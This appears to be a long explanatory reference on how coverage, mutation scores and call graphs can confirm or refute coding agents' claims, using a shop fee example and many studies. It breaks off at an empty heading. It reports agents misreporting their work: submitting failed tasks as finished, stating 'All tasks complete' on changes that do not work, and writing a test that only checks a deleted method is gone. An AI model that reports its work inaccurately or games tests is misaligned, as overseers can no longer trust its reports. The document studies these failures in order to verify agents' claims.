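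Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores caught more bugs. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% with random suites of the same size. The chance of catching a bug improved by an average of 11% for the Java bugs and 46% for the C bugs. These averages exclude the bugs for which the improvement was not statistically significant, 93 of the 231 Java bugs and 9 of the 68 C bugs. One explanation is that the benefit comes mainly at high scores, so a correlation calculated over the whole range can hide it. Killing more mutants may therefore be a good way to improve a suite, even if the score poorly predicts which bugs the suite catches.

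*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) disputes the practice of holding suite size constant, and argues that size is not a confounding variable. Adding a test can never lower coverage or the number of bugs caught, and large suites with low scores or small suites with high ones rarely occur in practice. Comparing random suites of equal size therefore removes much of the variation that matters to developers. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) also points out that developers seldom compare suites and usually have just one to evaluate. That study found that statement coverage predicted mutant kills better than branch coverage did across a large set of open-source projects.

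The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the imaginary example, coverage helps predict which suites catch the bug, since suites with 90% coverage catch it far more often than suites with 30%. But an agent that rewrote its three tests to run more code would be no more likely to catch it.

### Tests written by language models

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated these comparisons for tests written by language models, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They took 318 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J, each with a faulty version and a fixed one. They used 11 models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and ran two of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the faulty version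 of every method and another from the fixed version, which gave 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests in total.

A suite caught the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the faulty one. When the models had seen the fixed code, the correlations with bug detection were as follows:

| Score | All settings pooled | Across the 13 settings | Across settings, 10 tests per suite |
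|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.368 | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| Branch coverage | 0.385 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.379 | 0.573 | 0.587 |
| Killed mutants / all mutants | 0.475 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Killed mutants / mutants in code the tests ran | 0.511 | 0.493* | 0.532* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

All the figures are Pearson's *r*. Modified condition coverage requires tests for every combination of the conditions in a decision. For the pooled column, Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 suites at random from all the models and compared the suites' average scores with the share of bugs they caught. For the other two columns, they reduced each setting to one data point, so a high correlation means that models whose tests score better on average also have tests that catch more bugs on average.

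Within a single model, however, the correlations between coverage and bug detection were typically below 0.2, and those for mutation scores were also weak. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation. Each data point was an average over 100 suites, but averaging random draws leaves the expected correlation about the same as for single suites. So if you know which model wrote a suite, its coverage helps little in predicting whether it catches the bug in the method it tests.

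The two results may differ because of the models' ability. A stronger model may write tests that reach more branches and also choose better inputs and expected values. This would raise both coverage and bug detection, much as the number of tests does in the imaginary example.

Thirteen data points also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for the branch coverage correlation of 0.861 runs from about 0.59 to 0.96, and even this treats two settings of the same model as independent. The correlations also depend on how the methods are weighted, and the table weights them equally. When the researchers instead added up the branches of all the methods, so that large methods counted for more, the correlation for branch coverage fell to 0.542 and was no longer statistically significant. The correlation for killed mutants out of all mutants fell to 0.622.

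Suite size mattered much less than in the older studies. Fixing suites at 10 tests barely changed the correlations across models. At 3 tests, the correlations were still 0.679 for branch coverage and 0.702 for the share of all mutants killed. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because each suite was for a single method, so its size depended on how many cases the method needed. The older studies drew tests at random from an entire project, where each extra test was likely to reach something new.

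### When the code is already wrong

The results so far come from models that had seen the correct code. In this setting, the tests record how the code should behave, and the faulty version stands in for a later change that introduces a bug. The results measure whether the tests would catch that change.

When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the faulty code instead, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison, including across models. Models whose tests covered more of the faulty code did not reliably detect more bugs.

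For example, one of the bugs was in `StringUtils.equals`, which should return true if two pieces of text have the same content, even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned false when it compared "abc" stored as a `String` with "abc" stored as a `StringBuilder`. A model that was given the fixed code wrote a test that expected true for these inputs, but when the same model was given the faulty code, it wrote a test that expected false. The second test runs the faulty line and adds to coverage, but it passes because of the bug and would fail if someone fixed the method.

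Mutation testing can't fill the gap, because it needs tests that pass on the original program. The correct test for `StringUtils.equals` fails on the faulty method, so it would have to be dropped, while the test that expects false could stay. The remaining tests might then kill every mutant of the faulty method and score 100%, but only because the one test that exposed the bug had been removed. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't calculate mutation scores for the faulty code.

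Some test-generation tools apply a similar filter. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a new test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. It would therefore discard a correct test that fails because of an existing bug.

Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given faulty code still wrote some tests that exposed the fault, though far fewer than when they had the correct version. In their own experiment, they gave models the method and some surrounding code, but no description of what the method was supposed to do. A coding agent usually has the user's request as well, and it can run its tests and revise them. If it works out the expected results from the request, its tests may catch more existing bugs, but the experiment doesn't show whether coverage would then be a better guide to whether the tests catch bugs.

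### Judging the tests an agent has just written

The value of an agent's scores as evidence depends on what is known about the code. If the agent adds tests to a payroll program that has given correct results for years, it is reasonable to presume the code is right. High coverage and mutation scores are then some evidence that the tests would catch a regression, a later change that breaks something that used to work. If the agent has just written the code, nobody has established that it is correct, and the same scores are poor evidence of correctness.

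The shop's five delivery tests killed every non-equivalent mutant, so they are useful for catching later mistakes in the fee rules. Their score doesn't support the agent's fourth claim, that the fee is what the customer asked for, because the agent may have based the code and the tests on the same misreading of the request.

Even for code that is known to work, the strong correlations that Zhao and colleagues found are more useful for choosing a model than for judging one work report. A team could reasonably prefer a model whose tests average 80% branch coverage over one whose tests average 50% on the same code, but it couldn't conclude that one suite with 80% coverage is better at catching bugs than another suite by the same model with 70%. The correlations also may not hold for newer models or for languages other than Java, which all the programs were written in.

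Most of the evidence also comes from one set of bugs, Defects4J. Just and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all used it, as did Papadakis and colleagues for their Java programs. It contains only bugs that developers noticed, fixed and could reproduce with a test. Bugs that go unnoticed for years may be harder to catch, and coverage or mutation scores could be a worse guide to whether tests will catch them.

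If an agent says that it fixed a bug and added a test for it, running that test on the code from before and after the fix is a more direct check than either score. The test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Zhao and colleagues used the same standard to decide whether a suite had caught a bug. A test that passes on both versions doesn't detect the bug, however many branches it covers or mutants it kills.

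## What can a call graph show about a claim that code is unused or unaffected?

The shop agent's third claim is that `legacy_fee` was unused before the agent removed it. To check this, a call-graph tool has to examine the shop's code as it stood before the edit. Suppose that the old code included these lines:

```python
FEE_RULES = {"standard": shipping_fee, "legacy": legacy_fee}

def quote(order):
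    rule = FEE_RULES[order["scheme"]]
    return rule(order["total"], order["member"])
```

`FEE_RULES` is a dictionary that maps each pricing scheme's name to a function. The program's `main` function calls `quote` for every order, and `quote` looks up the function for the order's scheme and calls it. No line contains `legacy_fee(` except the function's definition, but the program calls it for every customer still on the old scheme.

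### Building the graph

A static analyser builds a call graph and then searches it:

1. It finds the call sites, the places in the code where one function calls another. Here they include `quote(...)` in `main` and `rule(...)` in `quote`.
2. It resolves each call site by working out which functions the call could run, and draws an edge (an arrow) from the caller to each of them.
3. It starts from the entry points, where execution can begin, and follows the edges. Any function that the search doesn't reach gets a negative reachability verdict, a statement that no path of calls leads to it.

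Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The call to `quote` is easy to resolve because `quote` is the name of a function. But `rule` is a variable, so the analyser has to work out what it may hold by following functions into the dictionary and out again. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in JavaScript as circular, because resolving some calls requires an analysis of how values move between functions, and that analysis needs a call graph.

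If the analyser can't resolve `rule(...)` and draws no edge for it, its search reaches only `main` and `quote`. It then reports `legacy_fee` as unreachable, along with `shipping_fee`, which the shop uses for every ordinary order. Testing the tool on a function that is certainly in use is therefore an easy way to check whether its verdicts can be trusted.

### Extra edges, missing edges and recorded calls

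An analyser could catch the call by linking `rule(...)` to every function that accepts two arguments. This would add the edge to `legacy_fee`, but also edges to functions that `quote` never calls. Joern, an open-source tool for analysing code, sometimes links calls in this way. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, wrote a small program with two classes that each had a `notify` method. The program used only one of the classes, but Joern linked the `notify` call to both methods.

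A missing edge in the call graph does more harm than an extra one when checking the agent's claim. A missing edge is a call that happens when the program runs but is absent from the graph. It hides the counterexample to the claim, so nobody has a reason to look further. A reader can dismiss an extra edge by reading the call site.

The alternative is to run the program and record its calls. A single recorded order on the old scheme would refute the agent's claim, whatever the static graph contains. But Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, call a recorded graph a lower bound on the program's real behaviour, because it includes only the calls made in those runs. If every order in the tests is on the standard scheme, `legacy_fee` won't appear in the recorded graph.

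The tests may not reveal the mistake after the deletion either. If the agent left the dictionary entry, Python would raise an error when loading the file, and any test that loads it would fail. If the agent removed the entry too, the tests would pass, but the program would fail on the next order from a customer on the old scheme.

A plain text search for `legacy_fee` would have found the dictionary entry, but it would find nothing if the program assembled the name while running, for example with `globals()[scheme + "_fee"]`.

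### Three claims that sound alike

Agents make several claims of this kind, and the same evidence doesn't refute all of them:

| Claim | What refutes it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "This function is unused." | A run from a real entry point that executes the function | A caller that is itself never used |
| "Nothing else calls it." | One call from another function, recorded in a run or confirmed by reading the code | A possible call that the analyser couldn't rule out |
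| "The change affects only this module." | Something in another module that behaves differently before and after the change | A call from another module to the changed code |

Suppose the only caller of `legacy_fee` were an old checkout function that nothing calls. Then the claim "nothing else calls it" would be false, but `legacy_fee` would still be unused, and deleting both functions would be safe.

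The third claim is about behaviour, so a call graph can only suggest where to look. If an agent makes `shipping_fee` faster without changing its results, the invoice module still calls it, but the invoices don't change. An effect can also spread without a call between the modules, for instance if one module writes a file in a new format and another reads it.

### Where the search starts

Whether code counts as unused also depends on the entry points. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski started their search from the code that runs when each file loads and from functions named `main`. This didn't work for the project fabric, which declares its entry point in its packaging metadata. Even in a hand-built call graph, the search reached only 1 of fabric's 81 functions. In another project, autojump, the script that starts the program had no `.py` ending, so it was missing from the graph.

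A library has no single starting point, because other people's programs can call any of its public functions. Analysts often treat all of those functions as entry points, which makes every public function reachable. If the shop published its fee rules as a package for other shops to install, a call graph of the shop's own code could not show that `legacy_fee` was unused.

If the only caller of `legacy_fee` were its own test, most developers would consider the function dead, but a search that counted tests as entry points would reach it. A check of the claim "unused" therefore has to exclude tests from the entry points, while a check of "nothing else calls it" has to count them as callers.

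### When most of the negative verdicts were wrong

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski built SourceLens, which takes warnings from a security scanner and uses Joern's call graph to determine whether the program can reach the code each warning refers to. If SourceLens finds that the program can't reach the code, it takes the warning off a person's list. They measured how often running a program contradicts this finding.

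They studied two small Python programs. Asciinema records terminal sessions, and Sublist3r uses search engines to find a website's subdomains. They ran each program with `coverage.py` and counted a function as executed only if a statement inside it ran, because Python runs the `def` line when it loads the file, even if nothing calls the function.

| | asciinema | Sublist3r |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 134 | 98 |
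| Negative verdicts from Joern's graph | 123 | 24 |
| Negative verdicts contradicted by a run | 113 (92%) | 19 (79%) |

The asciinema project's own integration script ran 86 of the 123 functions. Another 27 ran only in scenarios that the researchers wrote after seeing the verdicts, some of them aimed at particular functions. These runs still contradict the verdicts, because a function that runs is reachable, however rare the circumstances. The counts are lower bounds, because some of the remaining functions may run in circumstances nobody tried. Sublist3r had no network access during the runs, so the code that handles successful search results never ran.

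A newer release of Joern drew different edges but gave exactly the same negative verdicts.

#### A few calls cut off most of the program

Many of the wrong verdicts on asciinema came from the same pattern as the shop's dictionary. The program stores a class for each command, such as recording or playback. It later creates an instance of the chosen class with `args.cmd(...)` and calls its `execute` method, but Joern's graph lacked these edges. The researchers added missing edges one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. The first three made 27 of the executed functions reachable. The fourth, a call to a function used as a parameter's default value, added 23 more. Together, these four edges corrected 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts. Correcting all 113 took 50 edges, most of which added a single function.

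Other missing calls don't look like calls. A Python `with` block runs one hidden method when it starts and another when it ends, and reading a property looks like reading a stored value but runs a function. These two forms made up 29 of the 73 missing edges in asciinema.

The researchers also wrote 27 tiny programs to isolate such patterns. One calls a function through a dictionary, as `quote` does, and both releases of Joern missed the call. Joern's call graph would probably have supported the shop agent's false claim.

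#### A second graph made the same mistakes

The programs came from a benchmark with hand-built call graphs, which took an average of ten hours per project. In asciinema, the hand-built graph matched 66 of Joern's 123 negative results, but 57 of those 66 functions ran. The people who built the graph had missed some of the same calls as Joern or had not regarded them as calls, since the benchmark may not count property reads and `with` blocks. Agreement between two call graphs is therefore weak evidence that code is unused.

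The rates of 92% and 79% don't generalise to other programs. The benchmark has five projects, and the researchers chose these two because Joern's graph and the hand-built one disagreed about them. In a third project, face_classification, the two graphs agreed on all 23 negative verdicts, but nobody ran the program to test them. The study also covers only one tool, with one definition of an edge. When the researchers followed a further kind of link in Joern's graph, 10 more of asciinema's 123 functions became reachable, but none of Sublist3r's 24 did.

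#### Turning doubtful verdicts into "unknown"

SourceLens has a rule that changes a negative verdict to "unknown" if there are signs that the graph is incomplete near the function. It looks for five signs:

- The function's name starts with an underscore, which in Python marks private methods and those that the language calls implicitly.
- The target is a class whose methods are all unreached, or whose name suggests that a framework uses it.
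- The function has no resolved edge in either direction.
- There are few resolved edges in its file.
- There are almost no edges in the whole graph.

The rule changed 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. Most of these changes came from the names. Without the underscore sign, the rule would have changed only 14 verdicts in asciinema and none in Sublist3r. It also changed none of the five negative verdicts on security warnings, although all five concerned functions that ran. The missing edges were several calls further up the call chain, and the rule only uses signs from the function and its file.

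A rule that changed every verdict to "unknown" would catch all the wrong ones, so it also matters how many correct verdicts a rule leaves alone. The study has too few verdicts to measure this, because only 10 negative verdicts in asciinema and 5 in Sublist3r were not contradicted by the runs. The rule changed 3 of the 10 and 2 of the 5, and some of those may have been wrong anyway.

For the shop, the rule would give the right answer for a poor reason. If `legacy_fee` calls no other function and the graph shows no caller, it has no edges, so the verdict becomes "unknown". But any truly dead function that calls nothing would get the same verdict. If `legacy_fee` called a rounding function, that one edge could restore the false negative verdict.

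### How many calls do the tools find?

Researchers usually judge call graphs by recall, the share of the calls in some reference that the graph contains. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski collected most of the following figures from earlier studies:

| Language and tool | Result | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Python, PyCG | About 70% of calls found | Graphs built by hand |
| Python, PyCG | 49% of calls found | Calls recorded in 39 projects |
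| Python, PyCG | 76% of calls found, with every function as an entry point | Test recordings and manual inspection |
| Python, PyCG | 61% of calls found, along chains from the application's entry points | Test recordings and manual inspection |
| Java, 31 programs | Median of 88.4% of calls found | Recorded calls |
| Android, several tools | 61% of executed methods missed | Recorded runs |
| JavaScript, WALA | 62% of calls found | Not stated where Bhuiyan and colleagues quote it |

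All four figures are for PyCG. The 49% is low mainly because PyCG doesn't model calls on Python's built-in types, and those calls hardly matter when checking whether anything calls `legacy_fee`. The researchers behind the 76% and 61% attribute the difference mainly to how they computed accuracy. A recall figure without its reference is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust a verdict.

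Bhuiyan and colleagues report that CodeQL, another widely used analyser, found no target for 60% of the JavaScript call sites in their experiments. This figure doesn't measure recall, which would require comparing the graph with real calls.

Even when an analyser has high recall, many of its verdicts that a function is unreachable can be wrong. Suppose only one chain of five calls leads to a function, and the analyser has an independent 88.4% chance of finding each call. It then has only a 54% chance of finding the whole chain (0.884<sup>5</sup>). Real calls aren't independent, and a function may be reachable in several ways, but asciinema shows how much can depend on a single call near the top of the call graph.

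### Models that look for missing edges

Language models can help to find out why an analyser missed a call. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which compares static and recorded graphs of Java programs and gives each missing call to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent proposes a cause, such as a class that the program loads by a name it computes while running. CGRizz accepts the explanation only if three checks agree:

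1. Recording code detects the proposed pattern when the program runs.
2. A small test program reproduces the missing call.
3. A warning inserted into the analyser appears when it processes that pattern.

The researchers tried this on 1,459 missing calls across three analysers, WALA, OPAL and Soot. The agent explained 151 of them directly, and the researchers confirmed all 151 causes by hand. CGRizz matched another 1,227 to a cause it had already accepted. Of 100 sampled matches, 86 were right.

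The inserted warnings help check claims because they remain in the analyser and appear on new programs without any recording. Rafieian and colleagues estimate that they would flag between 74% and 92% of the missing calls in programs that CGRizz hadn't learned from, depending on the analyser. On eight further programs, the warnings covered 23 of 29 causes. If such a warning appeared at `rule(...)`, the verdict on `legacy_fee` should change from "not refuted" to "unknown", and a person would know which line to read.

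The study doesn't report how many warnings were false alarms. The researchers decided they couldn't count false alarms reliably, because a warning with no recorded missing call may still point to a real missing call that the runs never exercised. If the warnings appear on most programs, many true claims about unused code would become unknowns.

Another approach is to predict the missing edge. Bhuiyan and colleagues trained GRAPHIA, a neural network that works on a graph of the whole program, to rank the functions that a JavaScript call site might run. They first hid some edges that CodeQL had found in 50 libraries. GRAPHIA ranked the right function first in 42% of these cases and in the top five in 72%. CodeQL had resolved these call sites, although the paper's abstract describes them as ones that static analysis couldn't resolve. In a separate test on calls that CodeQL had missed in ten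 libraries, the right function was in the top five almost 72% of the time. The results varied widely by library, and GRAPHIA ranked the right function first for 68% of the calls in express but very few in qs.

A ranking that put `legacy_fee` near the top for `rule(...)` would be a good reason to try an order on the old scheme. The ranking wouldn't refute the agent's claim, because the model may be wrong, but seeing that order call `legacy_fee` would.

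### What happens when agents remove code

No study seems to have measured how often agents are right when they report that code was unused or that a change affects nothing else. Yang and colleagues identified eleven kinds of unfaithful claim, but neither of these claims has its own category. The closest evidence comes from studies of how well agents remove code.

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 34 Python projects and put back code that the developers had deleted, placing it where it broke existing tests. The agents had to find this code, which averaged 257 lines across about 16 files, and remove it without damaging anything else. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, fully succeeded on 23% of the 200 tasks. In all 154 of its failures, it submitted its work as finished rather than running out of time.

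Many failures left obsolete code in place, but agents also deleted code that the program needed, which is more dangerous. On the 113 tasks that had passing tests to break, 115 of the 791 runs (15%) made at least one previously passing test file fail. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but an existing test that called the method failed.

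Agents did much better on artificial programs. One of five tasks in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) was to remove every function that `main` never calls, directly or indirectly. Averaged over the tasks, agents stayed close to perfect as the programs grew, often because they wrote short scripts to search or analyse the code. The researchers had generated these programs from call graphs, so a complete graph existed from the start, unlike in real projects. Tracing calls is also not enough to decide which of two versions of a feature is obsolete.

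The rates in *RepoClean* don't measure how often agents' claims are wrong, because Yuan and colleagues scored the edits, not the reports. The obsolete code in the study also broke tests, whereas ordinary dead code causes no failures and gives an agent fewer clues.

### Predicting what a change affects

Researchers who study change impact try to identify which other code a developer will have to modify after a first change. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, labelled 263 bug fixes in Java projects by hand, separating the changes that fixed the bug from those that became necessary as a result. They then listed everything directly connected to the first group, such as the callers and callees of each changed method. On average, this list contained only 23.5% of the code that the developers had to modify, and they had to modify only 15.8% of the items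 on it.

Adding three cooperating agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised these figures to 33.8% and 32.9%. The agents could add code that the static analysis had missed, including methods that didn't exist yet, but they still missed about two thirds of the affected code. The labels are also uncertain, because when the three researchers labelled the same 100 bug fixes separately, their sets of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average.

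An earlier experiment by the same team, *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), had even worse results. GPT-5 received the names of the changed code and a link to the project, and its median score on 40 changes was 0, where 1 is perfect. It had to read the project through web searches and give each full name exactly, so the result is a poor guide to what a current agent with direct access to the files could do.

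"Affected" has a narrower meaning in these studies than in an agent's claim. If a change to `shipping_fee` alters the total on every invoice, the invoice module is affected in the agent's sense even if nobody has to edit it. The studies therefore don't show how often the claim "the change affects only this module" is false, but they show that a list of direct callers is a poor basis for it.

A call graph is more useful for choosing which tests to run. *TDAD* (2026) describes a system that selects tests after a coding agent's change by following several kinds of link from the changed files. The system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a direct link between a test and the changed code, but only 0.56 to a longer chain of calls. Its developers first set these values by judgement, then had an agent adjust them. For the shop, the selection should include any invoice test that leads to `shipping_fee`.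 If repeated runs of that test pass on the old version and fail on the new one, the change has affected more than the fee module.

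## Which claims can none of these tools refute?

The shop agent's fourth claim is that the fee is what the customer asked for. Suppose the shop asked for free delivery on orders "over 50" and the agent read this as 50 or more. Delivery on an order of exactly 50 should cost 5, but `shipping_fee(50, False)` returns 0. The claim is false, yet branch coverage is 100% and the five tests kill all six non-equivalent mutants. A call graph can't refute the claim either, because it shows only which functions use the fee.

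The tests also enforce the mistake, because `assert shipping_fee(50, False) == 0` fails on the corrected program. The corrected program is mutant 1, so one sixth of the perfect mutation score comes from tests failing on the behavior the shop asked for.

### The oracle problem

A computer can't work out from the code alone whether 0 is the right fee for an order of 50. This is an example of the oracle problem, the difficulty of judging whether an output is correct. Coverage tools avoid the problem because they record only which code ran. Mutation tools rely on the tests' assertions, including any that are wrong.

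The problem is easy to overlook when the same agent writes the code, the tests and the expected values. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April describe how an agent can misinterpret the specification and derive both the program and the tests from that misinterpretation. The tests can then pass even though both they and the program contradict the specification. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for instance by reading its code.

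*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a task that required default parameter values to work in both anonymous functions, such as `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. The model wrote code that handled only the anonymous form, and all of its tests used that form. The code failed both hidden test suites.

Mutation testing can expose a weak assertion, but not a precise one with the wrong number in it, like the shop's test for an order of 50. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a program to simulate how an elastic object moves. Its tests accepted any answer within a fixed margin of the expected displacement, but the margin was larger than the displacement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The delivered program failed all six of the benchmark's checks. Mutation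 testing could have revealed the weakness in the tests, because mutants with badly wrong answers would have survived.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each agent decided for itself when a request was finished, usually because its own tests passed. Hidden tests based on the developers' tests then graded the result. Depending on the model, 66% to 84% of the submissions passed. The failures include requests where an agent had to build on its own earlier mistakes.

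Models asked to review the finished code gave the right verdict only 53% of the time, so their reviews were not a good substitute for the hidden tests. When agents were told only that verification had failed and were given one chance to repair the code, they fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures. That message came from tests with independent expected values.

### Where the expected values come from

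Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much the source of those values matters. One model wrote a small Python function from a short request, and another wrote tests without seeing the code. Some testers received only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. Others also received a list of the rules the function had to follow. The researchers judged the final code with handwritten tests that the models never saw.

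In one comparison, testers caught all 30 bugs when they had the list of rules. They caught 27 with the same rules written as a paragraph, and 2 with a plan for dividing the task into cases but no rules. After repairs, the code was correct 38 percentage points more often when testers had the list than when they were told to cover edge cases. Writing twice as many tests without the rules barely helped.

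Testers without the rules also rejected a third of the functions that were already correct, while testers with the rules rejected none. In one example, a test checked for a duration written as "1h 0m 0s" when the right answer was "1h", so the repair step pushed the code towards the wrong format. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar failure by a small, 14-billion-parameter model. Its tests required an error for malformed input, which the problem never mentioned, so they rejected the problem's reference solution.

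The size of the effect in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment depends on its design. The requests deliberately left out rules that the list contained, so the testers with the list knew more. The list made no difference on tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm. But the result applies directly to the shop's fee, because a tester can work out from the words "over 50" that the fee on an order of 50 should be 5, but can't work that out from the agent's code alone.

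### Sorting claims by what could refute them

The table sorts claims by the evidence that would show them to be false. It is this reference's own reading, not a published classification.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | Can coverage, mutation testing or a call graph supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | "The tests run every branch" | A branch that no test runs | Yes, coverage |
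| Test thoroughness | "The tests would catch a mistake in the rules" | A faulty version that passes every test | Yes, mutation testing |
| Callers | "Nothing else calls `legacy_fee`" | A call from another function | Yes, a recorded call; a static graph gives candidates |
| Behaviour under a condition | "Members with free delivery pay nothing" | A run under that condition with the wrong result | In part; the tools can show that no test tries the condition |
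| Cause of a failure | "The crash came from the cache" | The same crash with the cache switched off | No |
| Deployment state | "The fix is live" | A running version that lacks the fix | No |
| Fitness for purpose | "The fee is what the customer asked for" | One order for which the customer wanted another fee | No |

A claim with a "no" in the last column can still be easy to check another way. For example, one command comparing two commits would have refuted the claim that production was "deployed and healthy".

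Claims about causes usually take more work to check. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an app played no sound. A helper agent suggested that one component in the audio processing chain might be producing an empty stream, and the final report stated this as fact. A coverage tool could have confirmed that the component ran, but that would fit every rival explanation equally well. The replacement code compiled, but that didn't show what had caused the problem. Later, the sound worked when the program bypassed a larger part of the chain, but the fault could have been anywhere in that part. Testing the claim would have required changing only the suspected component.

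### Three conditions that agents missed

The tools can partly check claims about how code behaves under a condition. In three of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent had made a real change, but it had no effect under some condition.

One program let users resume saved sessions on a branch, and the user wanted the list to leave out sessions that already belonged to the main branch. The agent added a filter, its tests passed, and it reported that the function `resumeSession` removed those sessions "before displaying results". But when an earlier step found a checkpoint in the current commit, it returned before collecting the IDs of the main branch's sessions, and without those IDs the filter was disabled.

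Branch coverage would have pointed to the problem if no test had taken the early return. If one test had taken it and another had run the filter, coverage could have been 100% with the combination still untested. Mutation testing would then have been more useful, because if a mutant without the early return survived, that would show that no test depended on the early return's behavior. A call graph would have been misleading, since it could include a path to the filter that the program doesn't always take.

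In the next case, the task was to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported, "All tasks complete." However, if a table's primary or foreign key was already composite, meaning that it consisted of several columns, the code returned before the step that restored missing indexes.

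Branch coverage is the right tool to start with here, because a test can take the early return only if its table has a composite key. But a composite-key table that already had all its indexes would also take the return, and the result would be correct. To refute the agent's claim, the test would have to start with a composite-key table that is missing indexes.

In the last case, an agent raised the default search limit from 100 to 20,000, but the web page kept requesting 100 results. Coverage would not have exposed this, because a direct call to the service runs the new default. Listing the callers and reading the arguments in each call would have. If the page contacts the service over a network, the call graph may have no edge between them, and a text search for `pageSize` would work better. Another check is to mutate 20,000 back to 100 and search from the page again. If the results stay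 the same, the agent's edit made no difference there.

In each case, a tool could find the condition, but refuting the claim also required knowing the expected result. The users' requests made clear which sessions, indexes and search results should appear.

### A second reader of the same specification

Sion and April use four letters to separate the ways in which a project can go wrong. R is what the customer requires, S is the written specification, W is the set of assumptions about the environment in which the program will run, and P is the program. A correct development meets two conditions:

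1. S ∧ W ⇒ R
2. P satisfies S

The specification and the assumptions must together guarantee what the customer wants, and the program must do what the specification requires. Sion and April identify four gaps that can open between intent and use, shown here with examples from the shop:

| Gap | Lies between | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the customer wants and the specification | The shop wants "over 50" but writes "50 or more" |
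| Conformance | The specification and the program | The shop writes "over 50" but the code uses `>=` |
| Evaluation | The tests that the agent can see and the specification | No visible test uses an order of 50 |
| Model | The assumptions and real use | The website sends totals in cents, so an order of 1 arrives as 100 and ships free |

Checking the program against the specification can close only the conformance gap. Sion and April propose closing the evaluation gap by hiding some tests from the agent. The specification or the assumptions may be wrong, so closing the other two gaps requires both a person's approval of the specification and evidence from the program in use.

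Sion and April then measured what a separate verifier adds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests. The same model then acted as a verifier in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation or tests. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then saw the program and added more. GPT-5.5, from another provider, separately acted as a verifier in the same way. Sion and April compared the tests on 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services, over five runs. They had registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

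| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests with a wrong oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| Other provider's model, fresh context | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The verifier in a fresh context did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34 (p = 0.006). The other provider's model did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. Changing the provider therefore didn't help here, but the study tested only one pair of models, which isn't enough to separate the effect of the provider from that of the models' abilities.

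The fresh context helped mainly with details that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, a payment service can attach an identifier to each request so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The identifier should belong to the user, not to one login session. In ten chances, the builder's tests never detected the fault that broke this rule or a similar one for page markers, while the fresh verifier's tests detected it six times.

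This is good evidence that a fresh context leads to more thorough tests, at least on small services. The advantage came from two of the three services, with no difference on equipment loans. The evidence doesn't show whether the verifier would catch a misread requirement, because the builder never misread one. All 15 programs it built passed the hidden tests.

The verifier's questions may be more useful for a claim like the shop agent's fourth. When the verifier had only the specification, it raised at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left some points undecided, such as whether an empty payment identifier was valid. The same-model verifier that worked in both stages asked about the empty identifier in all five runs, while the builder never did. A verifier that asked the shop about orders of exactly 50 could prevent the mistake, though it couldn't answer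 the question.

Even a few wrong tests can block correct programs if a single failure is enough to reject a program. Sion and April first counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as wrong, but 282 of these had failed because the software that ran them left out their arguments. In one run, the builder diagnosed the error and refused to change its code. With this fault, the combined tests of the fresh same-model verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. After Sion and April reran the affected tests with their arguments, the verifier's tests would still have blocked 8.

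### What a proof leaves open

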